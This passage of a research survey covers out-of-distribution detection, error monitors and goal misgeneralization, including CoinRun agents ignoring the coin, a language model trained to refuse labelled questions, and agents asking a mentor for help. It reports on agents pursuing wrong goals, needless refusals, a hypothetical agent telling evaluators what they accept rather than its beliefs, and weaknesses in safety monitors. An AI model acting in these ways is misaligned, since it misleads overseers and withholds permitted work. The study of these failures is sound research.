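| Score | New objects against ordinary photographs | New objects against sketches of familiar objects |
|---|---|---|
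| Maximum probability | 0.798 | 0.464 |
| Energy | 0.799 | 0.399 |
| ViM | 0.798 | 0.318 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.648 | 0.307 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.593 | 0.263 |

Mahalanobis distance scored a sketch of a familiar object as more unusual than a photograph of a new object 69% of the time. Some alarms about sketches would be useful, because networks often misread them, but an operator who wanted to detect new objects would mostly get alarms about sketches of familiar ones.

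Yang and colleagues tested whether sketches are easier to detect than new objects only because they are farther from the training data. They grouped images of new objects and artistic renditions of familiar ones by distance from the nearest ImageNet photograph, measured with a separate network trained on other pictures without labels. At equal distance, energy, ViM and a related score called ReAct still detected the renditions more easily. Zooming in on one photograph of an ostrich had a similar effect. The network remained 98% confident of the right answer, but the picture's ViM score fell from more normal than 99% of the new objects to more normal than only 61.6% of them.

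Yang and colleagues also ran the detectors on networks with random weights. Such a network has no training distribution, so every AUROC should be about 0.5. This was true for ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors scored blurred photographs as more unusual than ordinary ones and noisy photographs as less unusual. Part of the detectors' response to image quality therefore doesn't depend on anything the network has learned.

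With these clues removed, newer scores had almost no advantage over the 2016 baseline, maximum probability. On OpenImage-O, a collection from another source, a score called ASH-B beat the baseline by 5.5 points of AUROC. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH-B did 0.3 points worse than the baseline, and no score beat the baseline by as much as one point.

Standard detectors don't reliably flag changes in appearance (covariate shift). *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) tested detectors on altered versions of ImageNet and found that most were close to chance on small changes, with AUROCs of about 0.74 to 0.76 on larger ones. Even when standard detectors flag an input, they typically cannot distinguish a change in appearance from a new class, as *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes.

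### Benchmarks from 2026

Newer networks do much better on the older tests. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) combined eight networks, some recent and some older, with 21 detectors. The table gives the share of foreign images that the best detector accepted at the usual 95% threshold. NINCO is another hand-checked collection of new objects.

| Network | NINCO | ImageNet-OOD | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
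|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.4% | 64.1% | 80.2% |
| DINOv3-7B | 18.1% | 38.4% | 64.4% |
| EVA02-L | 16.9% | 18.8% | 65.0% |

These figures overstate the detectors' performance, because the researchers picked the best of 21 detectors separately for each entry after seeing the results. EVA02-L had also trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the pictures in ImageNet-OOD. Li and colleagues found that detection was much better for models with this kind of pretraining. DINOv3-7B, which learned its features from other data without labels, nearly matches EVA02-L on NINCO but not on ImageNet-OOD. This is consistent with pretraining on ImageNet-21K having helped EVA02-L on ImageNet-OOD.

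The last column shows a harder test, Fi-ImageNet-1k, which consists of photographs from ImageNet's own test set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. One photograph labelled "electric ray" shows a Denison barb, a small striped fish. Rozumnyi and colleagues started from 2,597 images that an earlier relabelling project had failed to assign to a class. Two annotators examined each image using a reverse image search, an AI-written description and pictures of similar classes, and a third joined them when they disagreed. The researchers kept 655 images, about 1.3% of the test set, that could be assigned to a specific class outside the 1,000.

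Every network accepted at least 64.4% of these images with each of the 21 detectors. The images come from the same source as the normal ones, and each had already misled the people who first labelled ImageNet, so the figure applies to unusually difficult cases. Like the nashi pears in the supermarket, they are new things that closely resemble something familiar.

Rozumnyi and colleagues then tested whether the features contained enough information to recognise these images as foreign. They used vision-language models, which represent pictures and words in the same space and classify a picture by the nearest class name. With only the 1,000 known names, the best scoring methods accepted 72% to 87% of the foreign images as known, depending on the model. A detector can also compare the picture with names outside the known classes and flag it as foreign if those fit better. Adding 20 close relatives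 of each known class, generated by a language model, lowered the average share accepted to 58.6%. Using the true names of the foreign objects lowered the average to 13.8%, and the best model's share to 6.0%.

So these models represented most of what distinguished the new objects, but the scores did not use this information. The remedy requires the right names in advance, though, and suggesting more related names per class eventually stopped helping.

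*MOOD* (2026) found no better results when it tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. With three ways of holding out unfamiliar materials, Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance had average AUROCs within about 0.05 of chance. Developers also can't safely choose a detector because it did best on someone else's benchmark, since *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) reports that the best score for a vision-language model changes with the kind of images that count as normal.

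### Corrupted images, where uncertainty holds up

Uncertainty scores are much better at a related task, ranking a network's correct answers above its mistakes. Mucsányi and colleagues tested 18 methods on ImageNet photographs that they corrupted with noise, blur and similar damage at five levels of severity. Accuracy fell below 25% at the highest level, but the AUROC for telling correct answers from wrong ones stayed almost constant for every method except Mahalanobis distance. The methods' confidence also remained about as well calibrated on slightly corrupted images as on the originals.

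This is good evidence that uncertainty can remain useful when the data change, but a fixed threshold can still become unsafe. Suppose a threshold withholds 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones at any level of corruption. At the network's normal accuracy of 78.5%, about 11% of the answers that get through are wrong. At 25% accuracy, 57% are wrong, although the ranking is as good as before. If confidence falls as the images get worse, the threshold will withhold more answers, and a smaller share of those that get through will be wrong.

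The finding also depends on the data. On CIFAR-10, the methods became worse at recognising mistakes as accuracy fell. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's greater variety may explain the difference. In the satellite tests described earlier, confidence did not fall as much as accuracy under heavy cloud. Damage to a photograph, such as blurring, usually leaves the right answer unchanged, so tests that use such damage provide little evidence about shifts that change the answer.

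### Detecting novelty and detecting errors

In the same study, Mahalanobis distance was the best method for detecting moderately corrupted images, but the researchers had tuned it specifically for those images. It was the worst method for detecting the network's mistakes on ordinary images.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the two tasks separately. Let f(x) be the network's answer and o(x) the right one. An ideal error monitor raises an alarm exactly when

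f(x) ≠ o(x)

An ideal novelty monitor raises an alarm exactly when an input comes from outside the training distribution, regardless of the network's output. It therefore rejects unfamiliar inputs that the network handles correctly, which makes the system less available, and accepts familiar inputs that the network gets wrong, which makes the system less safe.

Detecting new inputs can be very different from detecting mistakes. In one example, a network classified 93.7% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, but only 80.4% after researchers brightened them. Given 1,000 pictures of each kind, it would make 63 mistakes on the ordinary ones and 196 on the bright ones. A perfect novelty monitor would reject every bright picture, stopping 196 of the 259 mistakes but also discarding 804 correct answers. The gap is smaller when the new inputs belong to classes the network never learned, because every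 answer to them is wrong, but the monitor would still let through all the mistakes on familiar objects.

Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge safety monitors by the errors they catch. Zhu and colleagues' criterion, described earlier, is effectively the same. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) use a measure that also rewards the classifier for making fewer mistakes. They withhold the least confident answers, compute the error rate among the rest, and average this over all possible thresholds. They compared methods from four research fields across many kinds of shift, and the plain maximum probability did best overall.

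Which score performs better can depend on the task. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, maximum logit was 0.7 points better than maximum probability at separating new objects from all ordinary photographs, but 2.8 points worse at separating the network's errors from its correct answers. The two scores ranked the new objects almost identically. Maximum logit did better on the first task because it rated misclassified ordinary photographs as more normal. This improves the result on a novelty test, but a safety engineer would want those photographs flagged.

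Making a network robust to a change also conflicts with detecting that change. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, point out that a network robust to a change of appearance should give the same answer as before, but a detector can only pick up the change if something differs. Li and colleagues likewise object to using a network's predictions to detect such changes, because engineers deliberately design networks to ignore them.

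A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It must establish how many dangerous errors will get past the monitor, so error detection is the more relevant of the two tasks. Some errors are harmless, so *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) measures how much danger a car's monitor removes and how much remains, and checks whether the monitor intervenes only when a perception error is hazardous. Many monitors don't supply the numbers a safety case needs. According to *CUBICS* (2026), they typically report whether the system has violated a constraint, not how likely it is to fail.

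Novelty detection still has a supporting role, which is to detect when a monitor's measured error rate may no longer apply. Engineers measure that rate on labelled examples, and it applies only to conditions like those in which they collected the examples. The driving study assumes that a separate monitor will detect when the car leaves the conditions it was designed for. If that monitor relies on one of the scores in this section, it may respond to a change in the light but miss a change in what the road scene means. The measured error rate would then no longer apply, and nobody would know until someone had labelled new examples.

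## Agents that keep their skills and pursue the wrong goal

The models described so far mostly label inputs. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and receives numerical rewards for some of its actions. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, so that it collects more reward. For an agent, a human-relevant shift changes which action is right.

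In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) studied agents that still act skilfully after such a shift but pursue the wrong goal. In goal misgeneralization, an agent trained on a reward R earns little of it in a new environment because it behaves as if it were pursuing a different reward, R′. The two rewards went together in training, as colour and species did for the cats and dogs.

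*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022; a different Shah from the one who studied stacked pictures) describes an agent that lost its skill under one shift, and kept its skill but pursued the wrong goal under another. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and it learned to follow a partner program that knew the order. When the experimenters turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they swapped in a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it capably around every obstacle and collected one penalty after another, doing far worse than random movement would have. The agent observed these penalties, so its input contained evidence of the mistake.

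Goal misgeneralization is a different problem from a badly written reward. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent that exploits a flaw in its reward scores well on that reward, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on the reward that trained it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a single system can have both problems.

More skill does not necessarily help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of how the world responds and a learned estimate of the reward. A better model of the world makes clumsy failures rarer, but it also makes the agent better at reaching the wrong goal if the reward estimate is biased.

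Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test for telling goal misgeneralization from lost skill. The test compares how probable an agent's path would be if the agent were heading for some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were following a fixed set of reactions. They tried it on paths they constructed in a small grid. A path to the goal's old position and a path to its new position each had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while an aimless path had a probability of 0.07. The test separates purposeful from aimless behaviour, but a person still has to judge whether the agent is pursuing the right goal.

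### A coin at the end of every level

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test whether agents could play levels they had not seen. The character starts at the far left and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The agent is rewarded only for getting the coin, which in every level is the same as reaching the right-hand end.

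Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agent still competently reached the end of the level but generally ignored the coin. The recordings in *coinrun videos* show a similar agent dodging the monsters, reaching the end and staying there until time runs out, without getting a reward.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that moved and jumped to the right at random did almost as well, getting the coin in 55.50% of levels, because the coin often lies on the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the 3.63-point difference may come from the agent avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain view behind it.

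It is less clear whether the coin influenced the agents at all. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a hypothetical agent that could not see it. But when Shah and colleagues trained their own agent and then made the coin invisible, the agent's reward hardly changed.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it far more often in testing, and more variety helped further. In the replication by Shah and colleagues, scattering the coins over the last 20% of each training level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. A few exceptions among the stacked pictures had a similar effect.

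*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes such shifts by the share of levels in which the two goals require different behaviour. This share is α in training and β in deployment, and the danger is greatest when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. In the original experiment α was 0, and placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels raised it to at most 0.02.

How much variety is enough depends on the task. In another game, an agent learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese spread over larger and larger regions around the corner. The agents kept relying on the location until the region was quite large. Developers also have to know what to vary. Shah and colleagues observe that countless features of the world stay fixed during training, such as the absence of a pandemic, and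 any of them could matter.

Armstrong and colleagues, whose company owns the algorithm they used, offer a remedy that needs no new rewards. The agent explored 50 levels in which the coin had been moved, and the algorithm produced two candidate rewards that fitted the training data, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person compared a picture for each and chose the coin. After more training on that reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidates, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%. The images therefore contained enough information to distinguish the two goals, even though the original agent's behaviour did not reflect the difference.

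### Keys, shields and needless questions

In CoinRun, the wrong goal fitted the training data perfectly, but an agent can also learn a wrong goal that fits imperfectly. Langosco and colleagues also built a maze with keys and chests, in which each chest takes one key to open and only opening chests brings a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy, but the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before it opened the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. One likely reason is that the agent came across keys more often than it opened chests, which made keys an easier goal to learn.

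Sometimes the agent brings about the shift itself. In a game by Shah and colleagues, apples bring a reward, monsters bring a penalty, and a shield destroys the next monster that attacks. Agents trained on games of 25 steps nearly always had monsters around them, so shields were worth collecting. When the same game ran for 200 steps, the agents often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, so they collected fewer apples. Agents trained on games of 100 steps, which included stretches without monsters, did not do this.

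Language models can also keep their skills and pursue the wrong goal, without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten example dialogues about arithmetic. Each expression contained two unknowns, and the computer in the dialogue asked for their values before giving the answer. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But for 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?", although its instructions were to give the answer once all the values were known. All ten examples were consistent with a rule of asking at least one question before answering.

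Better feedback cannot always prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that answers questions about the weather, including some whose answers its developers cannot check. The agent might honestly report what it believes, or it might report whatever the evaluators would accept as true. If the evaluators make no mistakes in training, both kinds of agent get perfect scores. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method that uses feedback on behaviour alone can guarantee the honest kind, though their proof does not establish how likely the other kind is.

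### Orderly preferences outside training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used 298 agents to test whether agents behave erratically when their training fits several goals and those goals later require different actions. Each agent learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Some then trained again with another object, and some trained with an unrewarded distractor in the maze.

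The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used 24 objects, some with a colour or shape that had never been a goal, and tested each of the 276 possible pairs in 100 mazes. An agent that had learned to reach red crosses had received no training on whether to prefer a red ring or a black cross.

To check whether an agent's choices were consistent, Brown and Young gave each object a score s and assumed that

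P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

If an agent favours A over B and B over C, these scores imply that it favours A over C by a wider margin. No set of scores could fit an agent that favoured A over B, B over C and C over A. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted which object each agent would reach more often in the rest. Leaving out near-ties, they were right 89.73% of the time.

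Shape generally guided the choices of the 108 agents trained without distractors more than colour did. The cross had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. But in an earlier test by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line (89% of 102 trials). The preference for shape is therefore probably not a general rule. Even among the 108 agents, one trained on a red diamond responded more to red than to the diamond shape.

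Agents also kept preferences from earlier training. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new feature. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation.

After a shift, these agents mostly behaved as if someone had given them a definite set of preferences. This consistency makes the failure harder for an operator to notice, because an agent that wandered about would look broken.

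### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training changes those numbers.

1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten entries, one for each colour and shape. The entries for the object's own colour and shape are 1 and the rest are 0.
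2. Compute the object's value to the agent as v = φ · Sw. Here w holds the ten numbers that training changes, and the matrix S sets how fast each feature is learned and how far learning one feature affects another.
3. Turn the value into the probability that the agent reaches the object, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−v)).
4. Simulate a training stage by changing w in small steps that increase p + τ·h(p), where h is the entropy of p. The entropy term stops p from reaching 1, so v settles at 1/τ. A second stage starts from the w that the first one produced.
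5. Compare the predicted choices with those of the real agents, and adjust S, τ and the starting value of w until they match as well as possible. All 298 agents share the same 57 adjustable numbers.

If training continues until v settles, the new w is

w_new = w + [(1/τ − φ · Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] · Sᵀφ

The bracket measures how far the goal's value is from its target. The change is only in the direction Sᵀφ, which depends on the goal's features.

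As a simple example, suppose all features are learned equally fast and do not affect each other, w starts at zero, and 1/τ is 2. The table gives each feature's value after training.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

When the second stage begins in the last row, the red cross already has a value of 1 because it is red. The remaining 1 is split equally between red and cross. The second stage doesn't change diamond's value. If offered a black diamond and a black cross, this agent would favour the diamond, although crosses brought the most recent rewards. The real agents learned crosses faster than diamonds, so their preferences need not reverse in this way.

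The fitted model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of cases, or 79.03% excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object. On the first measure, a version that used only the last training stage was correct in 77.28% of cases. A version that used both stages but not their order reached 87.10%, so the order matters much less than the earlier goal. Brown and Young calculated these figures on the same agents they used to fit the model, but predictions for agents left out of the fitting were nearly as accurate. All the agents shared one network design and one type of maze, and each came from a single training run.

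### A model that responds to a label

The agents in the experiments above mostly failed to change their behavior when they should have. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model that instead changes its behavior when it should not.

The researchers used a set of multiple-choice science questions, each of which appeared under two labels, "Distribution: A" and "Distribution: B". They first trained a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the opposite. After this training, the model began about half its replies as Alice and half as Bob. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning on questions labelled A only, rewarding correct answers.

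| | Accuracy on label A | Accuracy on label B |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| After reinforcement learning on A | 0.63 | 0 |

The model now nearly always replied as Alice, so it refused every question labelled B. Training on B instead made it reply as Bob and caused a similar collapse on A. The questions were identical, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them.

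The paper explains this with a model whose behaviour is a weighted mixture of fixed policies. If policy i has weight w_i and earns an average reward r_i in training, the average reward of the mixture is

J = Σ_i w_i · r_i

Reinforcement learning raises the weight of policies that earn more than the expected reward J and lowers the weight of the others. On questions labelled A, the policy Alice earns rewards and the policy Bob earns none. Alice's behavior on questions labelled B does not affect these weights.

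Barzdukas and colleagues also used years as labels, building a model that mostly refused questions dated after 2024. Training on questions dated 2025 fixed the refusals for that year, and further training fixed them for 2026, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero. They describe these constructions as artificial, and each model had learned the refusals before reinforcement learning began. But even when the two sets were different collections of questions with no label, training on one drove accuracy on the other to zero.

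The label is irrelevant to a person because the right answer is the same either way. The model detects the change but responds to it wrongly. Its refusals are easy to see, whereas a CoinRun agent running past a coin looks much like one heading for a coin at the end of the level.

### Behaviour and uncertainty

Most of these studies recorded what agents did, not how uncertain they were. Brown and Young report how often an agent chose each object, and their accuracy measure treats a 60% preference the same as a 100% one. Some agents could have been quite unsure in individual mazes. Shah and colleagues did record the probability that Gopher would ask a question or give an answer, but they did not test whether this probability could serve as a warning. They also suggest, but did not test, training several models and deferring to people when the models disagree.

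Langosco and colleagues examined the CoinRun agent's critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come, while a separate actor chooses actions. In 950 images from different stages of the game, the critic's estimate was much higher near the end of a level, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. A low estimate could have warned an operator that the agent was heading away from its reward, but the critic made the same kind of mistake as the actor. These results do not show whether the representation shared by the actor and critic lacked information about the coin or contained information that they did not use.

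The agent's actor and critic had learned different wrong goals. When the experimenters let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, the critic's value estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. The actor went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times the agent reached it.

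## Whether an agent's uncertainty reveals its wrong goal

Moving the coin in a few training levels largely corrected the CoinRun agent, but developers can do this only if they know what to vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* acknowledges that its own training method needs levels in which the right and wrong goals require different behaviour. Developers without such levels before deployment may need another approach, and the paper refers to work on agents that ask for help. Trinh and colleagues (2024) tried this approach on CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. Their experiment directly tested whether an agent with a wrong goal becomes uncertain when that goal leads it to act wrongly.

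### Handing over control

The experiment used two agents trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The novice trained on ordinary levels, with the coin at the far right. The expert, which stood in for a human supervisor, trained on levels with the coin in random places. Trinh and colleagues then ran the novice on 1,000 levels with the coin moved. At each time step, a program computed an uncertainty score for the novice. If the score crossed a threshold, the expert chose the action for that step only. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and every other outcome earned nothing.

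Five of the scores used the novice's output. The novice's network computes a logit and a probability for each possible action, as a classifier does for each class, and the agent draws its action at random according to the probabilities. The agent asked for help when one of these was too low:

- the highest probability
- the highest logit
- the probability of the action it drew
- the logit of the action it drew

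The fifth score was entropy, and the agent asked when it was too high. The scores can differ at the same step. If the probabilities are 0.7 for "right", 0.2 for "jump" and 0.1 for "wait", and the agent draws "jump", the highest probability is 0.7 but the drawn action's probability is 0.2.

All five measure doubt about the next action, not doubt about the goal. An agent that runs past a coin may be sure of every step. An agent can also look unsure when the choice between actions has no effect. *Understanding RL Vision*, which examined the inner workings of a network trained on CoinRun, describes a version of the game in which three of the nine actions do nothing. An agent certain to stand still could give each of the three a probability of one third. Its entropy would be log 3, half the maximum of log 9.

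The other two scores came from Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description), an anomaly detector. It trains a network φ of its own to map normal inputs as close as possible to a fixed centre c, and the score for a new input is its distance from that centre:

s = ‖φ(x) − c‖

Trinh and colleagues trained the detector on the novice's observations in ordinary levels. One version took the raw images as input, and the other took the novice's representation of them from its second-to-last layer. If two images have the same representation, the second version must give them the same score. The first version can score them differently, but its training only pushes φ to map normal images close together, which doesn't require φ to encode where the coin is. If φ mapped every possible image to c, it would fit the training data perfectly but detect nothing.

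The researchers set thresholds from the scores in ordinary levels, for example at the 20th percentile of the highest probability. They then compared the scores at thresholds where the agent got help in the same share of time steps, because the main drawback of asking is that it takes a supervisor's time.

### Requests at the far wall

With any of the five action-based scores, the agent got the coin more often than it did without help, even when it rarely asked for help. The results did not differ significantly among the five. But when Trinh and colleagues examined the runs, they found that the agent mostly asked at the far right wall, where the coin had been in training, and rarely when it came across the coin in the middle of a level.

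They suggest that the agent asks at the wall because it has found no coin there and the level has not ended as usual. A simpler possibility, which doesn't require the agent to register the coin at all, is that its action probabilities at the wall are poorly settled. Training levels ended when the agent reached the coin, so it had little practice in what to do at the wall afterwards.

The agent's scores also crossed each threshold about as often after the shift as before it. A threshold at the 20th percentile made the agent ask for help on about 20% of time steps in the levels with moved coins, and the other percentiles matched in the same way. When the alarm rate equals the false alarm rate at every threshold, the AUROC is 0.5. This comparison is rough, because the expert's actions change what the novice encounters and a misplaced coin is in view for only part of a level. Still, if the coin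 were in view on a fifth of the steps, a detector that always caught it and raised false alarms on 5% of the other steps would ask on 24% of all steps, compared with 5% before the shift.

A late request for help can still be useful in CoinRun because the coin stays where it was and the expert can go back for it. In other settings the mistake may be final. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) score an agent by multiplying its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. If the chance is 0 on one of the first 100 steps and 1 on the other 99, the product is 0, and a request for help on step 101 doesn't change it.

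### Asking at random

Trinh and colleagues also tested an agent that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step. It did significantly better than the action-based scores for the same amount of help, and about as well as Deep SVDD. Deep SVDD clearly beat the action-based scores when it used the novice's representation, but barely beat them when it used raw images.

Random requests probably did well because they were spread over the whole level. If the agent spends 20 steps near the coin and asks for help at random on 10% of steps, the chance that the expert acts at least once there is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. An agent that makes all its requests at the wall gets no help near the coin. One expert action may be enough, since the coin is often in the agent's path and the expert may only need to stop the agent from jumping over it.

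The better Deep SVDD version also asked throughout the level. The researchers found no relation between its requests and the appearance of the coin, so it may have outperformed the action-based scores for the same reason random asking did.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley, summarises the work as showing that asking for help does "mostly" mitigate goal misgeneralization, though with substantial weaknesses. This is right if the comparison is with getting no help. But an expert who knows where to go improves the results whenever it takes over, and the random baseline shows how much they improve without an uncertainty score. Requests for help were timed worse with the action-based scores than at random.

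### Whether the representation contains the coin

To find out how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two more networks, here called selectors, to decide at each step whether the novice or the expert should act. They trained these selectors with PPO directly on levels with moved coins. Developers normally can't do this because they don't have the deployment environment in advance. One selector received the raw image and the other the novice's representation.

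Both did far better than every other method, and better even than the expert acting alone. They asked for help in different places, however.

| What the selector received | Asked with the coin present | Asked with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| The novice's representation | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The first selector consistently asked for help when the coin appeared in the middle of a level. The second seemed to ignore the coin and tended to ask near ledges, where the novice had to choose between jumping and walking on. Many of the coins in its training levels were on ledges, so an expert who took over there would often land on one.

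Trinh and colleagues conclude that the novice's representation probably does not capture the coin. Both selectors had the same incentive to locate the coin, but only the one that received the image used it. If the coin had been as easy to locate from the representation, the selector that received the representation would probably have used it too. Running right earned the same reward as going to the coin, so PPO gave the novice no incentive to represent the coin.

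This would be the first of the three causes of silence, a feature missing from the representation. But the second selector received the same representation as Deep SVDD and got much better results by using information about ledges. The representation therefore also contained a feature that was useful for deciding when to ask but that the anomaly score did not use. However, no one could have known that ledges mattered without training on the new levels.

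The evidence about the coin is indirect, because a selector can succeed with one strategy and never learn another, just as a classifier can learn colour and neglect shape. The second selector also made requests about half as often with a coin present as without one. If the representation contained no trace of the coin, and the scenery around coins were like the scenery elsewhere, the two rates would be equal. Requests near ledges do not obviously explain the difference, because if many coins lie on ledges, requests should be more frequent with a coin present. Either the scenery differs in some other way or the representation retains a trace of the coin.

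A more direct test would train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the novice's representation whether a misplaced coin is in view. If a good probe failed on the second-to-last layer but succeeded on the image, the case for a missing feature would be much stronger. Trinh and colleagues used the selector's behaviour to infer that the feature was missing. Their experiment also covers only one game, one training algorithm and one small object. They suggest that the coin's size may explain why Deep SVDD did poorly on raw images. In an image of 64 by 64 pixels, a coin 5 pixels wide and 5 high would take up 0.6% of the area. No other team seems to have published a replication.

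Earlier layers may well represent the coin. *Understanding RL Vision* analysed an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun levels and found directions in the third of its five convolutional layers that responded to particular objects, including one that responded to coins. Once, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, seems to have registered as a coin, and the agent's estimated chance of finishing the level rose from 95% to 98% for one step. That network differed in design from the novice's and played a slightly different version of the game. It may have detected coins mainly beside the final wall, where they usually appeared. But if the novice's network was similar, its middle layers represented the coin more strongly than its later ones, and a detector that used the middle layers might have picked it up.

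Another test in the article shows how hard it is to establish that a network lacks a feature. The researchers edited the network to remove the direction that responded to buzzsaws, one of the game's obstacles. The share of levels in which a buzzsaw killed the agent rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible and left the network unedited, the share was 32.20%. The edited network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws, which the first search had missed.

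### Cheese that the network does represent

In the maze game, where the agent heads for the top right corner instead of the cheese, the network's representation of the cheese is easier to find. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studied one of the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained and identified several channels (groups of activations that each cover the whole image) that track where the cheese is.

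*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* examined the last convolutional layer of the same network. Many channels could be read as a direction, such as "up" or "right". When the cheese was in its usual region, following these directions led to it. When the cheese was elsewhere, they often led to the top right corner. The network thus seems to represent the cheese at one stage and later replace it with a route to the wrong place. A detector that used only the later stage might be unable to tell this route from an ordinary one.

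The maze network may have kept the object in its representation because the agent needed to locate it during training. The cheese could be anywhere in a region of five by five squares, so the agent had to find it for the last few steps, whereas running right was always enough in CoinRun. A little variety in training may therefore be enough to keep an object in the representation but not to make it the agent's goal. An agent like this would be a better candidate for monitoring than the CoinRun novice if someone knew to look for the cheese.

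### Later tests of when to yield control

Members of the same team later compared 23 methods for deciding when the novice should yield control to an expert and when it should take it back (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*). The study used 19 environments, including video games, grid mazes and simulated robot arms. As before, the novice could not practise with the expert before deployment.

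The benchmark charges for help. On each step that the expert controls, the reward falls by

α · G / L

where G is the expert's average reward per episode, L is the average length of an episode, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the price. If the expert earns 10 in an episode of 100 steps and α is 0.5, each step of help costs 0.05, so 40 steps cost 2. At α = 1, an agent that always leaves the work to the expert earns about nothing. The benchmark combines results over several values of α, because different users would pay different amounts for help.

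Choosing a threshold is difficult without the deployment environment, so Danesh and colleagues simulate the handover in the training environment. The trained novice acts as the expert, and a less thoroughly trained copy acts as the novice. The researchers keep the threshold that works best for this pair. The method requires a rough idea of how badly the real novice will do after deployment, but it worked fairly well. Choosing thresholds on the real test environment instead improved results very little in most cases, though CoinRun was one of the exceptions.

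No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking at random at a rate chosen using this simulation again beat more elaborate methods in several of them.

In a climbing game and a grid maze where the agent had to cross lava, simple thresholds on the novice's output did nearly as well as selectors trained on the test environment. But in 10 of the 19 environments, such selectors did substantially better than the best ordinary method. In a task where a robot arm packs boxes, a selector that received only the novice's action probabilities scored 0.83, while the best threshold on the novice's output scored 0.73, so the output contained information about when to ask that a single threshold could not use.

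In 15 of the benchmark's 19 environments, selectors also did better with raw observations than with only the novice's internal features or its output. Danesh and colleagues take this as a sign that an agent trained only to do a task by itself does not acquire uncertainty information that is helpful and easy to extract. The finding makes it less likely that the CoinRun result is peculiar to that game.

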